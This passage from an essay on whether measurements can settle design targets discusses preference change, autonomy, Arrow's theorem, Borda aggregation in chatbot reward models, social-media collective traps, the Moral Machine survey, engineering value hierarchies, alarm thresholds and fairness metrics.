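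Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what a system should do, and find that each one either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. Under their own most cautious standard, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. The examples show that a standard can fail even when measurement is perfect, but they are tiny and invented, so they don't show how often real products change people in this way.

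Kanwal and Tran think that a system following that standard would too often do nothing, and that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it changes her. One limit is on conflict among her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. Another is on how dissatisfied she would be when looking back with the preferences she ends up with.

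This second limit wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up perfectly happy as a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, which might protect him. But someone has to decide how much influence counts as manipulation, and how much conflict or regret to tolerate. Kanwal and Tran include a symbol for each tolerance in their equations but don't specify its value.

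Other recent work faces the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change over time, and separates "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from those it might ignore. If someone changes her answer after more thought, that seems a reason to use the new one. If she has merely stopped reading all the information, it seems better to keep the old one. Evidence about how she reached each answer would help distinguish these cases, but the view that careful thought should count for more is a value judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing preferences from single users to whole populations.

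### Reasons to defer anyway

So far the case for giving people what they want has been that it is good for them. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, thinks this is the best reason to satisfy preferences, and that there is little reason to satisfy them when they are poor evidence of what will benefit people. Many people would disagree, because they think how someone lives is up to her even when she chooses badly.

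A retired man might spend his afternoons watching old chess matches on the app. He has a garden and knows that gardening would be healthier, but he prefers the chess. Our all-knowing team can't defend his choice by saying that he is the best judge of his own good, because it knows that here he has chosen the worse option for himself. Yet if it locked him out of the app every afternoon for the sake of his health, it would be treating him like a child. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do something.

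This appeal to autonomy is the strongest argument for deferring to preferences, because it applies even when the preference is bad for the person who has it. It is also a moral argument. The team can measure how long the man watches, how healthy he is and how much he would resent being locked out, but these measurements won't establish that he has a right to decide.

However, autonomy is mainly a reason not to interfere with people, and a company doesn't interfere with anybody by declining to build a feature they would like. Autonomy also gives little support to a company that deliberately produced the preference it now claims to respect. If the team spent a year making the man unable to enjoy anything but chess videos, it can't excuse itself by saying it is only deferring to his wishes.

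Opponents of paternalism often add that designers would misuse the power to overrule people. Designers may misjudge what is good for a stranger, or confuse it with what is good for the company. This argument depends partly on facts, such as how often designers have been wrong. But if a rule would save many people from harm while wrongly restricting a few, whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it is to restrict someone who was right, and a record of designers' errors can't show that.

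Hersch mentions a further reason for governments to follow preferences, which is the view that a democratic government ought to enact the will of the people whether or not that makes them better off. This argument doesn't apply directly to a company, because its users didn't elect it and its feed isn't a law. Users may still be entitled to some say in how a company runs a service they depend on, but that would need a separate defence.

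All these arguments become harder to apply when people don't have consistent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, the economist Robert Sugden (2004), a critic of preference purification, proposes that we judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, which doesn't require consistent preferences. Godden, in a review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, quotes its central claim that, as each citizen sees it, "more opportunity for that person is better than less", and adds that Sugden defends this approach because it treats people as responsible agents.

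The viewer in the earlier example keeps watching when the next video starts automatically but stops when she has to tap. On Sugden's approach, a designer can give her a switch for autoplay and leave the choice to her, even if she uses it inconsistently. He doesn't have to work out which choice expresses her preference.

Sugden proves that competition satisfies his opportunity criterion in a model economy where rational traders seek profit from customers who aren't rational. The proof doesn't establish why opportunity matters. For that, he relies on the intuition that opportunity and responsibility "have moral value". In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he also separates his defence of consumer sovereignty from welfarism, which judges how good a state of affairs is for society.

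Some people, however, want fewer opportunities. Participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to pay for a tool that would limit their own use the next day. Offering the tool adds an option today, but using it removes options tomorrow. Critics object that Sugden's responsible person is a poor model for people who want to restrict their own choices, because she has no wish to do so. A defender could reply that a free person may restrict her future choices, but would then have to explain why today's choice should govern tomorrow's.

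It can also be unclear which design offers more opportunity. Suppose one feed offers a thousand football clips, and another offers fifty videos on football, chess, music and news. The first has more items, but most people would say the second gives them more choice. They are counting differences that matter to them, so the comparison again depends on preferences or values.

Sgarro and Ramachandran prefer Sen's approach of looking at what people are really able to do and be, and having them debate which of these abilities are worth having. On their view, a man whose feed keeps narrowing towards whatever he last clicked on is losing freedom even while he gets what he clicks for, though he might answer that he has all the freedom he wants.

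## Whose preferences count, and how are they combined?

Even a team that knew exactly what was good for each viewer would have to make one decision for all of them. The rise in the average session from 5 videos to 6 in the A/B test doesn't settle that decision, because an average can rise even when most of the numbers it is calculated from fall.

### Ninety viewers and ten

Suppose the app has 100 viewers. With the old feed, 90 of them watch 3 videos per session and 10 watch 23, which makes 500 videos in total and 5 on average. With the new feed, the 90 watch 2 and the 10 watch 42, which makes 600 in total and 6 on average. To set aside the doubts about whether use is a benefit, suppose too that every video does its viewer the same amount of good. The team could compare the feeds in at least four ways:

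| Rule | Old feed | New feed | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 | New |
| Median (the middle viewer) | 3 | 2 | Old |
| Majority | 90 viewers do better | 10 viewers do better | Old |
| Worst-off viewer | 3 | 2 | Old |

A team that goes by the mean accepts that ten people gaining 19 videos each (190 in total) outweighs ninety people losing one each (90 in total). A utilitarian, who wants to do the most good overall, would defend this by arguing that a benefit matters equally whoever gets it. Someone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who have less would disagree. The company has its own reason to prefer the mean, because total viewing brings in advertising money.

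The old feed can also have the higher mean if we change how much good we assume each video does. The fortieth video of an evening probably does less good than the third. Suppose doubling someone's viewing does her the same amount of good however much she already watches. Then, under the new feed, each of the 90 loses about 0.58 of the benefit of a doubling and each of the 10 gains about 0.87, so the average benefit falls.

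The other rules have awkward cases too. Under majority rule, a team would ship a change that gave 51 people one more good video and made the other 49 miserable. The median can even fall when most people gain. If three viewers go from 1, 5 and 6 videos to 2, 4 and 7, two of them watch more, but the median drops from 5 to 4. And a team that looked only at the worst-off viewer would reject a change that helped 99 people enormously if it cost that viewer a little. (Majority rule is also hard to apply to an A/B test, which compares different people and so usually doesn't show who gained and who lost.)

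A team can mix rules, for example by maximising the mean on condition that nobody loses more than one video. The new feed just meets that condition, but it would fail if no losses were allowed. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe a city that can provide transport in two ways. Private companies could maximise profit on condition that they serve poor neighbourhoods to some agreed extent, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Money and access matter in both arrangements, but the poor neighbourhoods may end up with very different services. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best solution tends to lie right at the limit that a condition allows. Engineers who searched for the highest mean would therefore probably impose the largest loss on the ninety that the rule allowed.

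### Voting in circles

The team could ask viewers to rank the possible feeds and let them vote. Suppose there are three viewers and three feeds:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Clips | Films | News |
| Eva | Films | News | Clips |
| Farid | News | Clips | Films |

A majority prefers clips to films (Dan and Farid), films to news (Dan and Eva), and news to clips (Eva and Farid). Each viewer's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a circle, as Ana's did when she picked between cookery, football and news.

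Whoever chooses the order of the tests can decide the result. If the team compares clips with films first and then compares the winner with news, news wins. If it starts with films and news, clips win, and if it starts with news and clips, films win.

Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow, the economist who later helped lead the panel on pollution surveys, proved that this isn't just a fault of majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

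- The rule should produce a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should put it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences should always prevail over everyone else's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more).

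The theorem shows that any rule based on rankings has to give something up, and people can disagree about what, but this doesn't mean that groups can't make reasonable decisions. Circles also don't always arise. If the feeds differed only in video length, and each viewer liked a feed less the further its videos were from her favourite length, majority voting among an odd number of viewers would give a consistent ranking.

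### How strongly people care

Arrow's rules use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. If Dan barely cares which feed he gets and Eva cares a great deal, it seems sensible to give Eva's preference more weight. Adding up scores that measure how much each person gains would do this and also avoid Arrow's problem, but the scores have to mean the same thing for everyone.

Suppose Gita's choices fit a score of 10 for clips and 0 for films, and Hal's fit 0 for clips and 4 for films. Clips win by 10 to 4 in total. But Hal's choices fit 0 for clips and 20 for films just as well, and with those scores films win by 20 to 10. Choices between gambles could show that Hal's gap between films and clips is twice as big as his gap between films and news, but not whether it is bigger than Gita's gap between clips and films.

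The team could scale each viewer's scores to run from 0 for their worst feed to 1 for their best. Then a viewer who hardly notices the difference counts as much as one who cares deeply. If the team instead asks how much people would pay for the feed they like, the rich count for more. If it uses minutes watched, people with more free time count for more.

We make such comparisons, often with good reason. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a headache reasonably assumes that people with similar bodies who show similar signs of pain are suffering to a similar degree. She didn't get that assumption from her patients' choices.

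### The vote inside a chatbot

AI companies combine people's preferences when they train chatbots. In a common method, raters see two answers and pick the one they think is better. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to answers raters are more likely to prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

This method assumes that all raters score answers the same way and that their choices differ only through random error. In fact, raters want different things, and the reward model has no record of who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called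 the Borda count.

In a Borda election, an option gets more points the higher each voter ranks it. This amounts to ranking options by the average share of comparisons they win. Suppose a chatbot for college applicants can offer information about private tutors, grants or the college mascot. Sixty raters are well off and rank tutors first, grants second and the mascot last. Forty are poor and rank grants first, the mascot second and tutors last, since they can't afford a tutor.

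| Answer | Wins against tutors | Wins against grants | Wins against mascot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Grants | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Mascot | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Grants come first, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer tutors to grants. If the company drops the mascot answer, tutors come first. So including an answer that nobody ranks first changes which of the other two the chatbot learns to give, which Arrow's third condition forbids.

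The well-off raters could also get their way by lying. If they all claim to prefer the mascot to grants, grants fall to 40 per cent, the mascot rises to 50, and tutors win with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can give raters an incentive to misreport what they want.

They give a similar example about the Pell Grant, American financial aid for students from low-income families. Most of an imaginary chatbot's customers are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little, and the poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

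More comparisons wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option has the highest average value. Suppose 80 raters prefer not to hear about the grant and 20 prefer to hear about it. If hearing about it leaves each of the 80 one point worse off and each of the 20 fifty points better off, the average gain is 9.2 points. If the 20 gain only two points each, the average is a loss of 0.4 points. The raters would make the same comparisons in both cases.

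The reward model does rank answers by their average value if hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same way and the spread of those differences isn't too unusual. Asking people to rate each answer's value, instead of comparing answers, would also reveal the average, provided that their ratings were on the same scale. But following the average could mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

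They suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer, so a company can see where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers' helpfulness and others their harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread, one version of their method preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 per cent of the prompts, and was almost as accurate as the standard model about helpfulness. This cautious rule is like judging a feed by its worst-off viewer. It suits a company that wants to avoid harmful answers, but the company can't tell from the spread how cautious to be.

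### People who are not users

Suppose a prank video amuses 100,000 viewers and humiliates a shopkeeper who has never opened the app. His distress won't appear in the viewing log or in a survey of users, so no way of combining the users' answers will account for it. Laufer and colleagues warn that a decision can be "optimal" and still wrong if the objective leaves out the decision's harm to some people.

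People may also use a product because it makes life worse for anyone who doesn't. When the front rows stand up at a concert, everybody behind them has to stand to see. Each person is better off standing than being the only one sitting, but they might all prefer that everyone sat.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether social media is like this. In 2023 they recruited American college students and asked how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking an offer, which narrowed her minimum price to a $20 range. If the researchers picked her for the study, a computer would draw a sum of money. If the sum was above her minimum, she would deactivate and receive the whole sum, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

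The researchers first asked about quitting alone. They then asked students to suppose that everyone taking part at their university had been offered money to quit. Finally, students chose whether all the participants, including themselves, should deactivate together. At this stage a student could give up money to make it happen. The average results were as follows:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
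| Users, to quit alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Users, to quit when others have been asked to | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Users, for everyone to quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, for everyone to quit | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The average TikTok user needed $55 to quit on her own but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus, including her, to quit. In the researchers' model, she is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok, but she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one without it. She is therefore right to use it, even though she would rather it didn't exist. When students were asked why they used a platform they wished didn't exist, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

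These figures also depend on how individual answers are combined. On average, Instagram users would have paid $6 for everyone to quit, but the median user would have needed to be paid $10. A team would therefore conclude that users want Instagram gone if it used the mean, but that they want to keep it if it used the median. For TikTok, the mean and the median both favoured everyone quitting, and 60 per cent of users would have paid for that. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that including non-users raises the average payment for TikTok from $24 to $43.

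Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check whether students who dislike technology companies would give similar answers about any app. Students valued navigation apps less if everyone would lose them than if only they would, but the average value was still large and positive. The procedure alone therefore probably does not explain the results for social media.

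The results are less certain as an estimate of what all students want. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The researchers never carried out a mass deactivation, because they didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. Instagram participants had, on average, put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45 per cent. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Four weeks without it on campus may have seemed more attractive than never having it.

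Still, the experiment is good evidence that using a product doesn't imply approving of its existence. The students needn't have been impulsive or mistaken, so correcting for lapses of self-control wouldn't remove the problem. An ordinary A/B test could easily miss it too. If a messaging app gives a new feature to a few randomly chosen users, the test shows whether they do better with it while other people's apps stay much as they were, but not whether everyone would be better off if nobody had it. A company can even increase the use of its product by making it more unpleasant not to have.

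### Forty million decisions

Other people's preferences matter even more when a machine might kill someone. The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, asked people all over the world which lives a car should save when it can't save everyone. In each case the car's brakes had failed, and it could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

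In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions, collected in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Users saw 13 dilemmas per session, one entirely random and two on each of six features: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The website also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible.

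The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, roughly 75 per cent compared with 25. People also tended to save pedestrians crossing legally. They had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

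An average preference like this can hide disagreement. A gap of about 50 points could mean that everybody leans towards saving the young, or that half the participants always save them and the other half choose at random. Analysts also have to decide how much each country should count in the worldwide results. The researchers compared 130 countries, which had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. Without reweighting, the largest group counts more than 4,000 times as much as the smallest.

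These countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A carmaker following public opinion would have to choose between the world average and each country's opinion, and decide whether Japanese or Peruvian opinion counts when a Japanese tourist crosses a road in Peru.

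### Should the car hold a vote?

Awad and colleagues mostly present their results as information for policymakers. They argue that if the public rejects the rules that experts choose for self-driving cars, people won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. They also say that the public's ethical preferences shouldn't necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Yet near the end they come close to treating the survey as a vote, when they welcome the chance to decide as a community what is right and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

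The points-based proposal that Kim and colleagues criticised would do so openly. It is a Borda count if an outcome gets one point fewer for each place lower it is in someone's ranking. A car can't poll anyone in the second before a crash, so it would have to use a vote predicted from people's earlier answers.

Deciding by vote has some merit. Somebody has to decide what the car will do, and engineers have no special authority over who should live. A vote at least gives everyone who takes part an equal say, and many supporters of democracy would find that bridge principle attractive.

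Moral Machine participants chose to visit its website, and Awad and colleagues say that their sample may not match the population of any country. They call it "arguably close" to the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars. A pedestrian who has never heard of the survey could die under a rule based on its users' choices. In the dilemmas, participants also knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car might mistake a short adult for a child.

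The format of the questions shaped the answers as well. Participants had to choose one of two outcomes for each dilemma. Someone who thought social status shouldn't matter couldn't say so or ask the car to draw lots. They could at most ignore status when choosing. Participants also didn't have to give reasons, so a thoughtful answer counts the same as a guess. Some people would rather have citizens discuss such questions before deciding them.

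Even with a perfect sample and better questions, voters can wrong the people they outvote, as happened when black men lost the vote in Pennsylvania in 1838. If a car followed the average preference for executives over homeless people, it would kill a homeless man because other people valued his life less, and his own vote would make almost no difference.

In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed rules that partly conflict with the survey's results. Awad and colleagues report that Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, as most participants did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the survey.

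Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They don't conclude that Germany should change Rule 9. The survey is useful evidence for their prediction, but much weaker evidence against the rule. Someone could defend saving children first by arguing that they have more years left to live, and a supporter of Rule 9 could reply that a 70-year-old has the same right to cross the road safely. The number of people who chose to save the child doesn't help decide between these arguments.

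## Can engineering measurements set their own targets?

The ferry operator chose engine A because it turned 44 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, compared with engine B's 40 per cent. If measurements alone could ever justify a target, it seems they would do so in a case like this. Engineers also talk as if they could. When they say that an engine "ought" to reach 44 per cent, or that a drill is a good one, they seem to be reporting test results.

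ABET, the American body that accredits engineering courses, defines engineering design partly as using science to convert resources "optimally to meet a stated objective". Brey (2022), in *Understanding Engineering Design and Its Social, Political, and Moral Dimensions*, quotes this definition and notes that designers often don't state the objective themselves. Clients or marketing departments develop the product idea and give the engineers a description of the task. The target may therefore reach engineers as a number in that description, and they can easily mistake it for another fact about the job.

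### A good drill

Franssen argues in *The normativity of artefacts* that when we call something a good drill, we mean that it has certain features, and that because of them anyone who wants to drill a hole has a reason to use it. The user must also have the skills and circumstances needed to follow the drill's instructions, such as a working socket. Someone who doesn't want a hole has no such reason, however well the drill works.

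An engineering "ought" also depends on a goal. A workshop test can show that a drill makes clean holes quickly, but not that anyone should drill a hole in the wall.

The same tool can be good for one goal and bad for another. Sawing gypsum blocks for an interior wall ruins the saw, so amateurs are usually advised to use a cheap or worn one. A new, expensive saw may well cut the blocks better, but most people would be foolish to use it. Franssen adds that somebody who could afford a new saw every day would disagree. Engineers could measure both saws in every respect and still not know which to recommend without knowing something about the buyer's finances.

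Whether a fault matters also depends on the goal. The owner of a burnt-out iron has a reason not to iron with it, but she may have a good reason to keep it as a paperweight.

When an engineer says that an engine ought to reach 44 per cent, Franssen thinks he may mean either that the tests justify him in expecting 44 per cent or that he has a right to expect it because the maker promised it. The engine itself can't have a duty, since engines don't act for reasons. But a maker who sells an engine by promising that figure takes on a moral obligation, as Jones did when he promised Smith five dollars, and a buyer who gets only 41 per cent can fairly complain. Neither the prediction nor the promise shows that the target was worth setting, since a company could also promise and deliver a car horn that people can hear ten miles away.

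Franssen also thinks that an artefact can be morally good. Everyone has a moral reason to promote the use of public litter baskets, whatever they want, and unleaded petrol is morally better than leaded. These reasons are closer to what a designer needs, because they don't depend on the user's goals. Chemists can measure the lead in exhaust fumes, and doctors can measure its effects on children. But these measurements justify preferring unleaded petrol only if we add the premise that we shouldn't poison people, which people leave unstated because it is so obvious.

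### Which output counts as useful?

Efficiency is useful output divided by input, so somebody has to decide which outputs are useful before engines can be compared on efficiency. Energy is never destroyed, so all the energy that enters an engine as fuel comes out again as work, heat, sound or unburnt fuel. If we counted all of these outputs, every engine would be 100 per cent efficient.

The test bench counted only work at the shaft. Suppose that the ferry sails in a cold climate and the crew can use heat from the engine to warm the cabins. Engine A supplies usable heat worth 15 per cent of its fuel's energy, and engine B supplies 30 per cent. Suppose too that engine A needs a fuel that costs 20 per cent more for the same energy. The operator could then compare the engines in three ways:

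| Measure | Engine A | Engine B | Better engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, as a share of fuel energy | 44% | 40% | A |
| Work and usable heat, as a share of fuel energy | 59% | 70% | B |
| Work per pound spent on fuel (engine B = 100) | 92 | 100 | B |

Even if every figure in the table were accurate, the operator would have to stop counting the heat in summer, when nobody wants warmer cabins. Engine A would then rank higher in the second comparison too, although neither engine had changed.

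A more efficient engine doesn't necessarily save fuel either. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the rebound effect: a product that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people use it more and cancel out the saving. If the operator responds to engine A's 9 per cent saving by running 10 per cent more crossings, he burns about as much fuel as he would have with engine B. Whether that is a success depends on whether he wanted to cut emissions or get more people to the island.

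### Why a fuel should be inedible

An engineer can find out what a target is for by asking why anyone wants it. Van de Poel arranges the answers in a "values hierarchy" with three levels. Values, such as beauty or sustainability, are the most general. Norms spell out what respecting a value means in a particular context, and design requirements are specific enough to build to. A team can work down from a value, or start with existing requirements and work up to find the values they serve.

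Van de Poel, in *Design for values*, a set of lecture slides with the same title, applies the hierarchy to biofuels, which are fuels made from plants. The overall value is sustainability, which he divides into three narrower values. Part of the hierarchy looks like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Justice between generations | Reduce greenhouse gas emissions | High energy efficiency; no additional emissions from growing, producing and transporting the fuel |
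| Care for nature | Maintain biodiversity | Growing the crop does not harm biodiversity |
| Justice among people alive now | Avoid raising food prices | The crop is inedible and does not compete for farmland |
| Justice among people alive now | Provide opportunities for developing countries | People can produce the fuel on a small scale with limited investment |

Here energy efficiency is one requirement among many. Engineers want it to lower emissions, and they want lower emissions for the sake of future generations. If a less efficient fuel caused lower emissions overall, they would have reason to prefer it.

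People can disagree about each step down the hierarchy. Van de Poel's test is whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. If a company grows an inedible shrub for fuel in fields that used to grow wheat, bread may still become more expensive, which is why the hierarchy also rules out competition for farmland. Economists can investigate whether the shrub raises the price of bread, but they can't discover in the same way whether justice to poor people today belongs under sustainability. Someone who uses "sustainability" only for what we owe to future generations would leave the price of bread out of the hierarchy.

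The requirements can also conflict. For example, the full version requires a competitive price, and a large plantation might produce fuel more cheaply than small farms can.

### Adding up the scores

Van de Poel discusses a conflict of this kind involving NarxCare, software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids, which are strong painkillers. A woman called Kathryn couldn't get opioids because of her high score, which probably reflected medicine for her pets. Software that explained its scores better might prevent such mistakes, but it might also intrude on people's privacy.

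Engineers often deal with such conflicts by weighted scoring. They score each design on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight for how important the criterion is, and add up the results. Van de Poel gives an example with three designs, a weight of 3 for privacy and a weight of 2 for explainability. The last column of the table shows what happens to his example if we swap the weights:

| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Total, privacy weighted 3 and explainability 2 | Total, privacy weighted 2 and explainability 3 |
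|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

Design A ranks first with his weights but last when the weights are swapped. Similarly, the chatbot's frank answer scored lower than the flattering one when users' ratings got more weight.

Design B, which is moderately good at both, can't win whatever the weights are. If w is privacy's share of the total weight, A scores 1 + 4w, B scores 3 and C scores 5 − 3w. A beats B whenever w is more than 1/2, and C beats B whenever w is less than 2/3, so at least one of them always beats B. But if the company looks for a design that is good enough, and sets that at 3 or more for each value, only B passes. Choosing to add up weighted scores therefore rules out B before anyone has discussed the weights.

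The scores also contain judgements. An expert who gives A a 5 for privacy may be confident that A is better than the other designs, but not how much better. If she gives it a 4 instead, A's total with the original weights falls to 14, and C wins with 16. Van de Poel warns that a calculation isn't necessarily more objective, because the result depends on the measurement scale and other arbitrary choices. If the scores only rank the designs, Arrow's theorem also applies, with criteria in place of voters.

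Sometimes a team can reduce the conflict by rethinking what a value requires. If privacy means secrecy, an app should collect as little personal information as possible, which may leave it unable to explain much. If privacy means control over one's information, the app may collect more from people who have given informed consent. But a company that gets consent through a form nobody reads may have adopted a standard that is easier to meet and no longer protects privacy.

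A new invention can also help. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because a dam would cut off the tides and the salt water. The country eventually built a barrier that normally stays open and closes when a flood threatens. This was still a compromise, since a permanent dam would have been safer and higher dikes would have been better for wildlife.

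### When to stop the engine

An engineer who has only one measurement still has to decide when to act on it. Suppose a sensor on the ferry estimates the probability p that the engine has a serious fault, and an automatic system must either stop the engine or let it run. Stopping a healthy engine is a false alarm, and letting a faulty one run is a miss.

Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the system should stop the engine when:

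p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a cancelled crossing costs £2,000 and a wrecked engine costs £98,000, the threshold for stopping the engine is 2,000/100,000, or 2 per cent. If the operator also counts the danger to passengers and puts the cost of a miss at £1,998,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. When the sensor shows a 1 per cent probability of failure, the engine should keep running under the first threshold and stop under the second. A better sensor would estimate that probability more accurately, but it wouldn't help the operator decide how much to spend on protecting a passenger.

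The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that all of science involves judgements like this. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so Rudner concludes that making value judgements is too.

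Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should work out how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. In his example, tests suggest that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. We can't tell how bad it would be to accept this hypothesis wrongly until we know what the vaccine is for. The evidence may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children, and neither use is part of the hypothesis.

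Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, so she has still made a value judgement. This is not fully convincing, because someone can be 2 per cent confident of a fault without accepting any further hypothesis about her confidence. Dressel's *Inductive risk* also argues, for an idealised setting, that Rudner's reasoning doesn't show that a "perfect scientist" must make such value judgements.

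Who is right makes little difference to engineering targets. Jeffrey's scientist can stop at reporting a probability of 1 per cent, but the system on the ferry has to either sound the alarm or stay silent. Jeffrey accepts that in industrial quality control, the context makes clear what people will do with the result. If he is right, the person who sets the alarm makes the value judgement rather than the person who estimates p, but the ferry company may employ one engineer to do both.

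Even the aim of keeping expected cost low is a choice. Jeffrey discusses another rule, minimax, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and he describes it as extremely pessimistic. Since a needless stop costs only £2,000, minimax would stop the ferry's engine whenever there was any chance of a fault, and because there is always some chance, the ferry would never leave the harbour.

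### Two towns and one threshold

When engineers set thresholds for decisions about people, they may also want errors to be distributed fairly across groups. Suppose doctors refuse to prescribe opioids to patients whom a program flags as likely to misuse them. Researchers test the program on 1,000 patients in each of two invented towns, Ashby and Benton. Half of the patients in Ashby would misuse the drugs, compared with a fifth in Benton.

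The program seems to treat both towns equally. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who really would misuse opioids, is 80 per cent in each town. Its miss rate, the share of misusers it fails to flag, is 20 per cent in each. The full results are:

| | Ashby | Benton |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would misuse opioids | 500 | 200 |
| Number of these the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Patients who would not misuse opioids | 500 | 800 |
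| Number of these the program flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of patients flagged among those who would *not* misuse the drugs. A patient in Ashby who would take her medicine as prescribed is four times as likely to be left in pain as a similar patient in Benton.

Better programming can't make all three measures equal unless it removes one kind of error completely. Let b be the share of patients who would misuse the drugs, v the precision and m the miss rate. The program correctly flags b(1 − m) of all patients, and it makes (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of patients who would not misuse the drugs gives:

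False-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both towns but b is different, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program misses every misuser or never flags anyone wrongly.

The engineers could equalise the false-positive rates instead. If they let the rate in Benton rise to 20 per cent and kept the miss rate the same, the program would correctly flag 160 patients there and wrongly flag another 160, so its precision would fall to 50 per cent. They could also lower the rate in Ashby by flagging fewer people, but the program would then probably miss more misusers there.

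Doctors may want equal precision, so that a flag is equally reliable wherever the patient lives. Patients who would never misuse opioids may want equal false-positive rates, so that living in Ashby doesn't increase their risk of being refused pain relief. The test results show that the program can't satisfy both groups. To choose between them, the engineers need a view about what fairness requires here, and testing the program on more patients wouldn't give them one.

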